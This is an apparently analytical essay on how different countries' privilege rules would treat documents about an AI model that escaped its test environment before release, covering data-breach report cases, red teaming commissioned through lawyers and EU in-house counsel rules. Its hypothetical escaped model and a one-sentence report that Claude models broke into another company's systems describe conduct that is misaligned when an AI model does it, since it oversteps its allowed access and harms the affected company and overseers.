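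The decision protected only a small share of the seized material. The Supreme Court upheld the lower court's order, which had cancelled the seizure only of messages and emails to or from the firm's lawyers and of documents those lawyers had written. The company and its staff also appealed, but lost because they gave no reasons. Shin & Kim's *대법원 2026. 2. 20.자 2024모730 결정*, a law firm's note on the decision, warns that courts may decide otherwise where the seized advice is vital evidence. A safety letter could be vital in this way, as the best available proof of what managers understood about a model before they released it.

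The decision also covers only advice about criminal cases. Bizhankook reports that a second judgment six days later, 2025Do4422, repeated the principle within the same limits. Neither judgment protects a letter about an unreleased model that nobody is investigating.

### Article 26-2

The new Article 26-2 of the Attorney-at-Law Act, which the National Assembly passed on 29 January 2026, is broader. It lets lawyer and client each refuse to disclose two kinds of material. The first is confidential communications made to give or get help with a legal case or legal business, including those of prospective clients. The second is documents and data, including electronic ones, prepared for litigation, a criminal investigation or an inquiry in connection with a matter the lawyer has taken on.

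Bizhankook sets out four exceptions:

- the client consents;
- there is a serious public interest, for example because the lawyer joined in the client's wrongdoing or helped destroy evidence, or because the client means to use the advice for something illegal;
- the lawyer needs the material in a dispute with the client;
- another statute specially provides otherwise.

By most accounts, the article takes effect on 20 February 2027, but The Asia Business Daily's *ACP to Take Effect in 2027, but Impact Is Immediate* notes that it will also cover earlier communications and documents. A letter a law firm writes to an AI company today would be covered.

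Korean lawyers disagree about who must have written the case documents. BKL describes them as documents "prepared by an attorney". The translation by Lee (2026), in *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2026*, describes them as documents prepared for litigation, investigation or inquiry in connection with a case the attorney has accepted, without specifying who must write them. Document B's status depends on this difference. On BKL's reading, a testing firm's report does not qualify, and the law firm would have to argue that the report is part of its confidential communications with the client. Under Lee's translation, the report could qualify if it was prepared for an inquiry. A report made before release, when there was no inquiry, might still not qualify.

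The article leaves the most questions open about administrative agencies. The Fair Trade Commission already had its own rule, a 2023 amendment to its investigation procedure that, according to Chambers, generally keeps officials out of companies' compliance departments. BKL points out that officials collect documents department by department, so the rule protects advice in the legal team's files but not a copy in a sales manager's inbox. The new article should close this gap because it protects the communication itself, whoever holds it.

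It is unclear how the amendment will do so. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it specifies no remedy or consequence if an agency ignores the privilege. Chambers lists as unresolved who may decide that an exception applies, when, and by what procedure. Kim & Chang's *Korea Codifies Attorney-Client Privilege Rule* (2026) expects companies to be able to refuse labour inspectors without risking a fine. However, the journalist 박's *기업수사 더 어려워지나* describes calls for concrete rules on what happens to a document while a company and investigators on site disagree about it.

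The exception for other statutes may be the widest. Most agencies work under a law that lets them demand documents, and the article does not explain whether such a general power counts as a special provision. If it does, the privilege would give little protection outside criminal cases. If the other statute has to mention legal advice expressly, few agencies could override the privilege. Foreign AI companies may also have less protection. Kim & Chang read the article as covering only lawyers licensed under the Korean Act, while Chambers treats the position of foreign lawyers as unsettled, so an American law firm's letter to an American developer may not be protected in Korea.

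### Japan and France stop part of the way

Japan's main rule still depends on who holds the document. Article 105 of its Code of Criminal Procedure lets lawyers, like doctors and clergy, refuse the seizure of things entrusted to them that contain someone's secrets. The article does not give clients the right to withhold the same documents kept at home. The lawyer's right ends if the client consents, or if the refusal is an abuse meant only to benefit an accused person who is not the client.

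Even the scope of the lawyer's own right has been disputed, specifically whether a right to refuse seizure also bars a search. Carlos Ghosn, the former Nissan chairman, fled Japan at the end of 2019 while awaiting trial. On 29 January 2020, Tokyo prosecutors investigating the escape came to the office of Junichiro Hironaka, who had been defending him. The lawyers invoked Article 105 and told the prosecutors to leave, but they entered by a back door and forced locks inside. Hironaka and colleagues sued, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court held the search unlawful but awarded no damages.

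In December of the same year as the search, Japan's competition authority, the Fair Trade Commission, began to protect some legal advice held by the company itself. Its procedure covers confidential communications with an outside lawyer about a suspected cartel, where the company might seek a reduced penalty for cooperating. The company must mark the documents, store them apart from its other files and limit how many people know their contents. It then hands them over sealed, and an official outside the investigation checks whether they qualify before the investigators see them. Original business records do not qualify, and the procedure does not apply in criminal cases.

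This rule protects communications, but like a custody rule it depends on where they are kept. The advice must be stored separately at the company instead of with the lawyer. It therefore has the same weakness as a custody rule, since managers can use the advice only by taking it out of storage. The rule also does not cover advice about an escaped AI model, which has nothing to do with a cartel. In Japan, the law firm could refuse to hand over Document C and its own copy of B, but investigators could take D. They could also take the testing firm's copy of B, because Article 105 does not list AI testers among the protected professions.

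France asks a different question. Its 1971 statute on the legal profession covers the letters and opinions of independent lawyers with professional secrecy in every field, whether they give advice or conduct a defence. That would seem to put France with Switzerland. But in criminal searches the Court of Cassation, the highest court for criminal cases, protects only part of this material. In January 2026, in case no. 24-82.390, it held that an outside lawyer's advice escapes seizure only if it serves the defence. Other advice remains secret in the sense that the lawyer may not divulge it, and a prosecutor may still take it away. (A separate French law deals with advice from in-house lawyers.)

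For a company that consults its lawyers early, the French test has much the same effect as the stricter German decisions on timing. A letter about whether to release a model looks like advice if it is written before anyone has accused the company, but a letter on the same facts looks like defence if it is written after a prosecutor has contacted it. The earlier letter is therefore less likely to be protected, although it is more likely to prevent harm.

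### The letter on the laptop

The results below for Documents B, C and D assume that the law firm's lawyers hold the licence each country requires and that nobody used the advice to commit an offence.

| | B: testing firm's report | C: law firm's letter, in its files | D: same letter, on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Depends on why the law firm ordered it, not on who holds it | Protected | Protected while it stays confidential |
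| Switzerland | Protected if it belongs to the exchange with the lawyer | Protected | Protected |
| South Korea, from February 2027 | Unsettled | Protected, with the four exceptions | Same as C |
| Japan, outside cartel cases | Law firm may refuse to give up its copy | Law firm may refuse | Not protected |
| France, in a criminal search | Seizable unless it serves the defence | Seizable unless it serves the defence | Seizable unless it serves the defence |

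D is the only document whose protection can change when it is taken to another country. A safety chief who carries a laptop containing the letter from New York to Tokyo or Munich takes it from a country that protects it to one that usually does not. A mail server that copies every message to several offices can have the same effect. In practice, a multinational developer has to plan for the least protective country in which a copy exists.

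People also use D, while C stays in the law firm's files and avoids the risks that come with use. The safety chief reads D, forwards it to the team that runs the test environment, adds comments and pastes a paragraph into a slide. Under a communication rule, each of these steps slightly changes what is protected. The paragraph that repeats the lawyers' advice can remain privileged on the slide, while the chief's own remark that the network settings need fixing is ordinary engineering. If the chief pastes the letter into a public chatbot for a summary, Heppner suggests that its privilege may be lost, because Rakoff held that any privileged information Heppner typed into Claude had lost its protection.

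D also creates difficulties for investigators. They can apply a custody rule by asking whose office they are in, but a communication rule requires someone to look at the documents, because a laptop can hold both privileged letters and test results, often in the same email thread. In decision 2024Mo730 the protected letters were mixed in with some 120,000 other items. BKL advises companies to put a privilege heading on every exchange with counsel, so that officials can filter them out by keyword. A dishonest company could put the same heading on its test logs. The heading would have no legal effect under Fisher, but someone would first have to notice the false heading and open the file.

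The best argument for protecting D, the advice letter in the client's hands, is that C is worth little without it. Legal advice to a company has to reach the people who make decisions, and a client who cannot safely keep a letter will ask for a phone call instead. If regulators could seize D, lawyers would tend to write fewer letters, and regulators would gain little after the first few cases. White's reasoning in Fisher supports this argument. The letter exists only because the client sought advice, and the client might not have asked if the agency could read it.

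However, the laptop copy can prove that the advice arrived, which the law firm's copy cannot. If the letter warned that the company had to report the escape, and the safety chief opened it a week before release, D shows that the chief knew of this duty by then. A regulator doesn't need this evidence to find out whether the model is dangerous, but losing it matters more if the regulator wants to punish the company for staying silent on purpose. Korea's serious public interest exception and the weighing test in 2024Mo730 allow a court to consider that loss. The ordinary American rule does not, unless the client was using the lawyer to commit or conceal a crime or fraud.

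## Evaluations commissioned through counsel

Engineers, rather than the client or its lawyers, wrote Document B, the testing firm's report on the escaped model. Even a country that protects the lawyers' letter whichever laptop it is on may therefore treat B as an ordinary technical report. Having a law firm order the report makes protection more likely, but judges also ask why the company wanted it, and they have often refused to protect a report that the company would have needed anyway.

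### Experts who help a lawyer advise

The American rule on privilege for experts comes from the case of Louis Kovel, an accountant at a New York tax law firm. When a grand jury was investigating one of the firm's clients, Kovel refused to answer questions about the client's affairs. The prosecutor argued that an accountant could not claim lawyer-client privilege even if lawyers employed him. The trial judge agreed and sentenced Kovel to a year in prison for contempt.

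In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, overturned the sentence. The judges compared the accountant to an interpreter, whose presence does not end the privilege when a lawyer and client speak different languages, because accounts are a foreign language to many lawyers. The client must still be speaking in confidence to get advice from the lawyer. Golding & Golding's *Kovel Letter Attorney Client Privilege Risk in IRS Voluntary Disclosure* quotes the limit that the court set: "if the advice sought is the accountant's rather than the lawyer's, no privilege exists". Courts have since narrowed the rule further.

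Some AI testing fits this rule well. Lawyers will find evaluation logs at least as hard to read as accounts, so a testing firm that explains a company's existing logs to its lawyers is doing roughly what Kovel did. But a firm that runs its own hacking exercises and reports how dangerous the model is produces new evidence and gives an engineer's opinion on it. If the company mainly wants that opinion, the Kovel rule doesn't cover the work.

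### How much of the purpose must be legal

Engineers, executives and lawyers all use safety reports. Courts need a rule for documents with such mixed purposes, and they have chosen different ones.

Most American courts apply a "primary purpose" test for lawyer-client privilege. On the strict version, a judge weighs the legal reasons for a communication against the business reasons and protects it only if the legal ones were the main ones. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied a much more generous version in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc* (2014). Harry Barko, who had worked for the defence contractor KBR, accused it of inflating costs and taking kickbacks in wartime Iraq, and wanted the files of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered KBR to hand them over, because defence regulations and company policy had required the investigation and KBR had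 not shown that it would have made the documents only to get legal advice.

Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion reversing that order. He thought it often impossible to identify one primary purpose when a communication had two that overlapped. The privilege applied if obtaining legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation, even if a regulation required the investigation. It also covered the many interviews that non-lawyers conducted under the direction of KBR's lawyers. This matters for AI because the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. In Washington, at least, a legal duty to run a test would not by itself defeat a claim of privilege over the test, although a law may entitle a regulator to the results on other grounds.

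The appeals court for California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has not gone that far. In 2021 it kept the primary-purpose test and left open whether it would accept the Washington version. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the California case, which concerned an unnamed law firm and a client's tax affairs, but in 2023 it left the question unsettled, according to the Reuters column *Appeals court halts ‘shockwave’ attorney-client privilege ruling*.

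Work-product protection depends instead on whether the company prepared the document because of a current or expected lawsuit. The document may also have other uses, but it is not protected if the company would have produced it in much the same form with no lawsuit in prospect.

English and Australian courts require the legal purpose to be dominant. In *Medibank Private Limited v McClure* (2026), a dispute over a health insurer's reports on a cyberattack, the Federal Court of Australia defined this as the "ruling, prevailing or most influential purpose". An important legal purpose is not enough, nor is an executive's honest belief that it came first. The claim also fails if another purpose was equally important. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), among the closest privilege cases to an AI safety evaluation, the House of Lords, then the highest English court, ordered the railway to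 disclose its internal report on a fatal collision because the railway had wanted the report as much for safety as for its lawyers.

The leading modern English case gave companies more protection. ENRC, a mining group, received a whistleblower's allegations of corruption, which its lawyers and a firm of forensic accountants investigated. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud, demanded the lawyers' interview notes and the accountants' work. In 2018 the Court of Appeal held that litigation privilege covered both, since ENRC had good reason to expect a prosecution. The court treated investigating to avoid a prosecution the same as preparing to defend against one.

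English law also limits lawyer-client privilege in a way that matters a great deal for B. When no litigation is in prospect, the privilege generally covers only communications between lawyer and client. It doesn't protect an outside expert's report to the lawyer, even if the report was written solely to help the lawyer give legal advice. Australian courts will protect such a report if legal advice was the dominant reason for it.

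### Reports on data breaches

Judges have had few chances to apply these tests to AI evaluations but many to apply them to reports on data breaches. After a breach, a company's lawyers commonly hire a security firm to examine the computer logs and write up what happened. The law firm ordered B in much the same way. The main difference is that a hacked company can usually expect lawsuits within days, so a developer testing an unreleased model would have a harder time claiming privilege under the same contract.

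The standard example of a successful privilege claim involves the American retailer Target. After hackers stole its customers' payment card data in 2013, two separate teams from the contractor Verizon investigated. One worked on behalf of the card companies, and Target did not claim privilege over its work. Target's outside lawyers hired the other team, which reported to them and to a task force that Target had set up to keep the lawyers informed. In 2015 a federal magistrate judge in Minnesota let Target withhold all of the second team's material except email updates from the chief executive to the board, which gave no legal advice.

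Clark Hill, a law firm, made the same two-track argument in Washington and lost in 2021. A Chinese dissident, Guo Wengui, had sued the firm after hackers took his confidential information from its systems. Clark Hill's outside lawyers had hired the consultancy Duff & Phelps, and Clark Hill argued that its usual security contractor had run a separate investigation for business purposes. Judge James Boasberg found no sign that the contractor had produced its own findings, and the Duff & Phelps report seemed to be the only full account of the breach. The report contained detailed security advice, and Clark Hill had shared it with its leadership, its IT staff and the FBI. Boasberg concluded that the firm had wanted Duff & Phelps's security expertise more than its lawyers' advice, so Kovel did not apply. The report was not protected even under the generous American test from the KBR decision,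 which binds that court.

Capital One, a bank, signed a services agreement with the security firm Mandiant in 2015 and paid it a retainer for help with incidents. In July 2019, days after confirming a data breach, the bank and its outside lawyers, Debevoise & Plimpton, signed a new agreement with Mandiant. The services and payment terms stayed the same, but Mandiant would now work under the lawyers' direction and report to them. Its report went to Debevoise, and later to the bank's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountants. In 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, and a district judge agreed. Nobody disputed that the bank had expected lawsuits, but because Mandiant was already under contract for the same services before the breach, the bank had not shown that the report would have been different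 without them.

Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores in Pennsylvania, tried to withhold a report by the security firm Kroll and lost in 2021, partly because of how its lawyers had described the investigation. They hired Kroll to find out whether an intruder had compromised any data and, if so, how much. The judge reasoned that a company still asking whether there had been a breach could hardly be preparing for a lawsuit over one, and Rutter's own representative had testified that nobody was thinking about lawsuits then. The claim of attorney-client privilege also failed, because Kroll's report, which Rutter's received, gave facts and not legal advice.

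Australian judges look at the whole company's reasons for commissioning a report, and these can outweigh careful work by its lawyers. A breach at the telecoms company Optus in September 2022 exposed data on up to 9.5 million customers. The Federal Court of Australia's *Singtel Optus Pty Ltd v Robertson* (2024) describes how Optus's general counsel brought in the law firm Ashurst within a day. Ashurst formally engaged the consultancy Deloitte and gave it a privilege protocol. A lawyer sat in on every interview, and Deloitte delivered its report only to the general counsel and Ashurst.

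However, Optus had announced an "independent external review" by Deloitte almost three weeks before Ashurst signed the contract. The board's resolution asked Deloitte to examine the causes of the attack, the company's management of cyber risk and its response, and did not mention legal advice. The general counsel gave evidence of his own legal purpose, but the chief executive, who had discussed the review with him, gave none. The court accepted that the legal purpose was real but held that Optus had not proved it was dominant. According to *Federal Court to Optus no privilege for multi purpose report*, a note on the case by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, judges will often assess a report's purpose when the company commissions it. A contract that the lawyers sign later may not change that purpose.

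The clearest comparison comes from the health insurer Medibank, because one company, with one law firm, got opposite results for two sets of reports on the same breach. Medibank hired the security firm CrowdStrike on 12 October 2022, the day after a security alert, to shut out the intruder. The contract already described the work as support for legal advice and told CrowdStrike to label its documents accordingly. In the Federal Court of Australia's *McClure v Medibank Private Limited* (2025), Justice Rofe did not believe that description, since CrowdStrike's real job was to stop the attack. On 18 November the law firm, King & Wood Mallesons, re-engaged CrowdStrike for what appeared to be the same services. Four days later, one of its lawyers asked for a report explaining which systems the intruder had entered and when. Rofe held that this report was privileged, as was another that answered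 a lawyer's follow-up question. The information that CrowdStrike had collected earlier was not. (An Ontario court has also refused to let a company shield the facts of a breach this way, in a case about the laboratory group LifeLabs.)

Deloitte's three reports for Medibank were not privileged, although key paragraphs of Deloitte's engagement letter were identical to those in CrowdStrike's. Medibank had told the stock market that it was commissioning an outside review to learn from the event and would share the key outcomes where appropriate. It had also let APRA, its financial regulator, comment on the scope, because it hoped to avoid a separate review by APRA. Mallesons passed the reports to the board and to APRA, but Deloitte also briefed the board directly, often with many managers in the room. Deloitte's team also met the chairman without lawyers present. Rofe contrasted explaining a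 past breach to lawyers with preventing a future one. She did not read the disputed reports, partly because she expected them to be full of references to privilege that would not show whether they were privileged.

Medibank sought leave to appeal and lost in March 2026. The appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia accepted that a retainer through lawyers can be strong evidence of a legal purpose, but said it has no "talismanic significance". If the wording of an engagement letter could decide the matter, they said, privilege would depend on drafting rather than substance.

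In the failed claims, the judges gave less weight to privilege wording than to whether the company already had a contract for the same work, whether its technical staff had a separate report to use, what it had told the public, and who read the result. The most successful request in the Australian cases was also the narrowest, a lawyer's question about something the lawyer needed to know. These factors could count against AI developers. Many of them publish policies promising to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and a judge could treat such a promise much as Rofe treated Medibank's announcement. Safety evaluations are also forward-looking, since developers mainly use them to decide what to fix and whether to release a model.

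### The ruling that favours companies

The strongest recent decision the other way arose from a bribery scandal. After federal prosecutors charged Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives, in 2020, the electricity company FirstEnergy received subpoenas and its share price fell by 45% in a day. The company and its board hired two law firms to investigate. Shareholders suing FirstEnergy asked for everything the investigations had produced. The trial judge agreed with a court-appointed official that the investigations had served mainly business and personnel purposes, and ordered FirstEnergy to hand the material over.

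The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, set that order aside in *In re FirstEnergy Corporation* (2025). A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Robust Privilege And Work-Product Protection For Internal Investigations* (2025) explains that the judges asked whether the company had sought legal advice, not what it later did with the advice. They observed that few companies facing such legal dangers would have no business concerns as well. They answered the argument that the lawyers had merely gathered facts by saying that there is "no such thing as legal advice without facts", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations* (2025). The investigations also met the "because of" test for work product, since they had begun immediately after the criminal complaint and the subpoenas. The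 full court declined to rehear the case in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Full Sixth Circuit Passes on FirstEnergy Investors’ Info Bid* (2025).

An appeals court decided FirstEnergy, while the American breach rulings come from trial courts and do not bind other courts. But they may not conflict much, because lawyers led the FirstEnergy investigations and assessed the company's criminal and civil liability, whereas in the breach cases security engineers wrote about computer systems. Haynes Boone's *Importance of Attorney Oversight to Maintain Privilege Over Internal Investigations* stresses that FirstEnergy faced actual government investigations, not just the possibility of them. A developer about to release a model normally faces neither. Still, under FirstEnergy, if the developer sought B for legal advice, a regulator could not defeat the privilege claim in Ohio merely by showing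 that executives later used B to decide on the release.

### Three versions of Document B

The table shows the predicted outcome for B, depending on why the law firm ordered it. The predictions are based mostly on cases about other kinds of report.

| Reason for ordering B | United States | England | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine test before release | Probably not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected |
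| Test after an incident, with lawsuits expected | Protected if the company would not have had much the same report anyway | Protected if the lawsuits are the dominant purpose | Protected if it answers the lawyers' questions, but not if it is a general review |
| Test of a specific legal question, such as discrimination | Probably protected | Not protected unless litigation is in prospect | Protected if legal advice is the dominant purpose |

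A routine test has the same weakness as the Mandiant report, to a greater degree. The company tests every model, so it would have commissioned something like B without a lawyer, and no lawsuit is expected. Its best American argument would rely on KBR and claim that compliance with safety laws was one significant purpose of the test. But KBR protected an investigation into possible wrongdoing, which Kavanaugh found hard to distinguish from the one in Upjohn. Under Clark Hill, a judge would probably still ask whether the company was buying the lawyer's expertise or the evaluator's.

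After an incident, the privilege claim is much stronger if the engineers investigate separately and write their own report. If the report commissioned through counsel is the only explanation of how the model got out, the engineers will need it to repair the test environment, and the company will be in Clark Hill's position. The claim is also stronger if the incident gives someone a reason to sue. Few people would have one if a model reached the open internet and harmed nobody, but a company would if a model broke into its systems, as Claude models did to another company in 2026. In England the company would need to expect adversarial proceedings, and a regulator's early requests for information are usually not enough to show that.

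The invented case, in which the company has not yet released the model, falls between these two versions. As far as anyone knows, things have gone wrong only in the company's own tests. A judge who followed Rutter's might say that the company was still finding out whether it had a legal problem.

Lawyers have their own reason to want a test when it helps them answer a specific legal question. If an employer will use the model to rank job applicants, for example, the lawyers choose which protected groups to compare and how large a gap in the scores would create a legal risk, then use the testers' results in their advice on discrimination law. For the escaped model, the question might be whether the escape counts as a serious incident that the company must report under the AI Act. A test for that purpose could be narrow, and much of what the engineers want to know would be irrelevant to it.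 England is unusual because this version, the most purely legal of the three, gets no protection there until someone expects a lawsuit. The company's lawyers could avoid the problem by running the test themselves and putting the results in their letter of advice, though few law firms could do that well.

### Privileged red teaming

Lawyers have turned these rulings into advice for AI companies. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, explains how to conduct red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) under American lawyer-client privilege. The three are lawyers at firms that advise companies on AI, and they wrote while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force. They begin with the problem that good red teaming produces many documents, which an opponent can use to show that the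 company knew of a flaw and did too little about it. Companies may therefore prefer to write less down.

One proposal is to copy the two-track investigation Target ran after its 2013 data breach. One team would test the model's performance for business reasons, and another, under outside counsel, would look only for legal risks. Outside counsel would hire the second team, preferably from a different firm than the one doing the business testing, and the engagement letter would state that the work will assist legal advice. The second team's reports would connect each finding to a legal consequence, and the lawyers would record how they relied on the reports. Inside the company, only people who deal with the legal risks would see that team's results.

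This approach has substantial limits, and Eichen and colleagues acknowledge most of them. No court had ruled directly on privilege over red teaming when they wrote, and they offer "no guarantees". They warn that involving lawyers in routine tests that raise no real legal question may weaken the claim to privilege. Because privilege doesn't protect facts, they think an opponent can question employees about what the model can do, even if the employees learned it only from a privileged report. That would help the opponent when a test commissioned by a lawyer is the only record, although an employee's memory of a summary is a poor substitute for thousands of logs.

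Their advice on disclosure is harder to reconcile with safety. They recommend giving regulators and the public as little of the privileged work as possible, or none, because even a summary might waive the company's privilege over the rest. A company that followed this advice fully would share its most legally sensitive findings with the fewest people. Its engineers would have to rediscover the same flaws in the business track or rely on what the lawyers chose to pass on. If they did rediscover them, regulators could ask for the business team's report, and privilege would have kept little from them. The two-track method is therefore least troubling when the business track is thorough.

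The closest ruling on a test of an AI model came in a copyright case, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. Before suing, lawyers for a group of writers had questioned ChatGPT about their clients' books, and they attached some of the answers to the complaint. OpenAI asked for the rest, including any tests that had failed to support the claim. In August 2024 a federal judge in California refused to order this, because the lawyers had written the questions themselves and their choice of questions revealed their thinking about the case. They had given up protection only for the material they used in the complaint. A developer's law firm that designed its own questions for an expected lawsuit could cite this decision. The decision would be much less useful if a testing firm ran its standard set of hacking exercises, because those would not reveal any lawyer's thinking.

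### The testing firm's copy

The testing firm will normally keep a copy of B, along with drafts, notes and logs of its runs. It is not a lawyer and has no privilege of its own. It is in the same position as Kovel, whose employers told the prosecutor that he could not disclose anything about the client's case without the client's consent. In the United States and Australia, its copy should therefore have the same status as the law firm's. If the privilege claim over B fails, the regulator can demand the report from either firm.

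A confidentiality clause in the contract stops the testing firm from volunteering the report, but it generally gives no right to refuse a legal demand. The parties to such contracts know this. In the Optus case, the company promised in its letter to Deloitte to cover the reasonable cost of complying with any subpoena or request for Deloitte's files.

Privilege does not cover anything the testing firm had before the lawyers hired it, as with CrowdStrike's earlier data. There are few specialist testers, and a developer may well want its lawyers to hire the one that already knows its models. That firm may hold years of results from ordinary contracts. Hiring it also exposes the developer to the argument that defeated Capital One, that the lawyers had merely taken over work already in progress. A new firm avoids both problems but has to learn the system from the beginning.

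American civil procedure gives the testing firm some separate protection. If a party hires an expert to prepare for a lawsuit and does not intend to call that expert as a witness, an opponent can normally question the expert only in exceptional circumstances, chiefly when it has no practical way to get the same facts elsewhere. An opponent can often send its own engineer to inspect a bridge or a car, but it can test an AI model itself only if the tested version still exists. If the company has since retrained or withdrawn that version, the testing firm's logs may be the only remaining evidence of how it behaved, which would make the opponent's case for seeing them much stronger. The rule on experts governs lawsuits, and an agency investigating under its own statutory powers may not be bound by it.

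## In-house lawyers' files

Document E, the in-house lawyer's notes on the escaped model, would probably be privileged in San Francisco but mostly unprotected in a European Commission investigation. American law treats in-house lawyers much like lawyers at a law firm, while the EU's courts hold that a lawyer employed by the client is not independent enough for privilege to apply.

### The European rule

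The Court of Justice created the privilege that applies in the Commission's competition cases in a 1982 judgment, and no EU regulation sets it out. The case arose after AM & S Europe, a zinc company in Bristol, refused to hand over some of its legal papers to Commission inspectors. The judges compared the member states' laws and found that they generally protected letters between lawyer and client, but on different terms.

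The Court of Justice of the European Union derived two conditions for legal privilege from what member states' laws had in common, and restated them in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals & Akcros Chemicals v Commission* (2010). The communication must be connected to the client's rights of defence, and it must come from an independent lawyer, "not bound to the client by a relationship of employment". That lawyer must also be entitled to practise in a member state, which in practice now means any country in the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

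Under AM & S, the defence condition can cover letters written before an investigation began, provided they concerned the same subject. A law firm's letter about the escaped model could therefore qualify even if it was written before release, though the Munich Local Court would have required proceedings to be foreseeable first.

The Court based the independence condition on its view that lawyers collaborate in the administration of justice and must help the client "in full independence", subject to professional discipline. On this view, privilege is the counterpart of that role. The American explanation, given in Fisher, is that clients might say less without protection. A client can confide in an employed lawyer as easily as in an outside one, so by that reasoning it hardly matters whether the client employs the lawyer.

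### Five documents in Manchester

The case that settled the position of in-house lawyers began on 12 February 2003, when Commission officials, with help from the British competition authority, started a two-day inspection at the Manchester premises of Akzo Nobel Chemicals and Akcros Chemicals. They suspected a cartel in heat stabilisers, additives used in making plastics. The companies' representatives said some of the papers were privileged. The inspectors wanted to look at them briefly to judge the claim for themselves. After a long argument, they reminded the representatives of the consequences of obstructing an investigation. The head of the team then went through the papers with a company representative beside her.

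Five documents remained in dispute. CMS's *No Legal Professional Privilege for in-house lawyers in EU competition cases* (2007) describes how she divided them. Set A was two copies of a typed memorandum, one with handwritten notes that mentioned contacts with a lawyer. She was unsure whether these were privileged and put copies in a sealed envelope. Set B was a group of handwritten notes by Akcros's general manager, which the companies said he had used to prepare the memorandum, and two emails between him and a Mr S. in Akzo's legal department. Mr S. was a member of the Dutch bar and Akzo's coordinator for competition law. She decided that Set B was definitely not privileged and put copies straight into the case file.

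According to the Commission, one of the two emails asked for comments on a draft letter to a third party and the other contained changes to the letter's wording. The Commission did not rely on either email when it fined the companies in November 2009. The judges still let the companies continue their appeal because, in their view, an official breaches privilege by seizing a privileged document, whether or not anyone later uses it.

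In October 2003 the president of the EU's lower court, Bo Vesterdorf, granted the companies interim relief. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm critical of the eventual result, calls his reasons for protecting in-house advice convincing. But in September 2007 a chamber of the same court, now called the General Court, ruled against them.

That 2007 judgment did extend privilege by accepting that a paper which never went to a lawyer can be privileged if the company wrote it exclusively to seek an outside lawyer's advice in its defence. Without such a rule, a company could not safely write down the facts its lawyer needs. The company has to prove that exclusive purpose, and discussing the paper with a lawyer or preparing it under a compliance programme is not enough. The Set A memorandum and the manager's handwritten notes both failed this test.

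The court sided more with the companies on procedure. It held that a company may refuse inspectors even a quick look at a paper if that would reveal its contents, and that the Commission should then seal a copy and leave it unread until the company has had a chance to go to court. The inspectors in Manchester had not followed these rules, but the companies gained nothing from that because none of the papers was privileged.

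An exclusive-purpose test is harder to pass than the dominant-purpose test in England and Australia, and much harder than the D.C. Circuit's test in the KBR case. Document B, the testing firm's report, would qualify for privilege in Brussels only if the company wanted it solely to get advice from an outside European lawyer. HSF Kramer's *No change for in-house lawyers' EU legal privilege status* (2025) advises companies to hire technical experts through such a lawyer, but this helps only when the company has no engineering use for the result.

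### The independence argument

The appeal that reached the Court of Justice concerned only the two emails with Mr S. Britain, Ireland and the Netherlands supported the companies, and so did several associations of lawyers. The judgment of 14 September 2010 went against them. Its reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. EU law protects communications with lawyers because lawyers assist the administration of justice, and they can do so only if they are fully independent.
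2. Independence depends on professional duties and also on the absence of an employment relationship with the client.
3. An employed lawyer depends on the employer economically and cannot ignore its commercial strategy, so finds it harder to deal with a conflict between professional duty and what the employer wants.
4. Bar membership and contractual guarantees can reduce this dependence but cannot bring it down to the level of an outside lawyer's.
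5. Communications with in-house lawyers are therefore not privileged, whatever guarantees a particular lawyer has.

Mr S. was about the best example the companies could have found. His contract required Akzo to respect his independence as a lawyer and let him comply with all his duties to the Dutch bar, which supervised him. Dutch rules also provided an impartial way to resolve disagreements between him and the company. The judges accepted that such rules may strengthen an in-house lawyer's position, but did not think they made him comparable to an outside lawyer. They added that his second job as competition coordinator could affect Akzo's commercial policy and tied him more closely to the company.

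The third premise is plausible as a generalisation, but it shows only that in-house lawyers tend to be less independent than outside ones. It doesn't show how much independence privilege requires, or that every outside lawyer has enough. A partner whose firm earns a third of its fees from one AI developer may have more to lose by annoying it than a salaried lawyer with strong protection against dismissal. Goodwin's *The In-House Lawyer Question* (2025) makes the same point about the pressure on outside lawyers to keep clients happy. The Court avoids this difficulty through the second premise, which defines independence as incompatible with employment.

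The disagreement is over the first premise. If privilege exists so that clients will talk to their lawyers, the test should be whether employees would tell an in-house lawyer less without it, and they probably would. If privilege is a concession that public authorities make to an independent profession, the Court is entitled to ask who belongs to that profession. Independence also matters for a practical reason under either theory. An in-house lawyer who refuses to help with something unlawful may lose their livelihood, whereas an outside lawyer loses a client, so privilege for in-house lawyers carries more risk of covering wrongdoing.

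The judges also rejected the companies' other arguments. The companies said that modern competition law had made in-house advice more important, but the judges answered that the relevant regulation was meant to strengthen the Commission's powers of inspection and did not deal with privilege. The companies also said that the rights of defence should include a free choice of lawyer. The judges replied that a company consulting its in-house lawyer is consulting one of its own employees, and that anyone who seeks a lawyer's advice must accept the restrictions on that lawyer's profession. They also found no predominant trend among the 27 member states towards protecting in-house advice.

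### The officials' brief and its critics

When the Commission evaluated Regulation 1/2003, which governs its competition investigations, companies and in-house lawyers asked it to reconsider Akzo. In a November 2025 policy brief, *Legal professional privilege in competition law investigations* (Kadar, Abbott and colleagues, 2025), officials of its competition directorate concluded that nothing should change. HSF Kramer notes that the brief does not necessarily state the Commission's official position, though it is a good guide to how its competition officials think.

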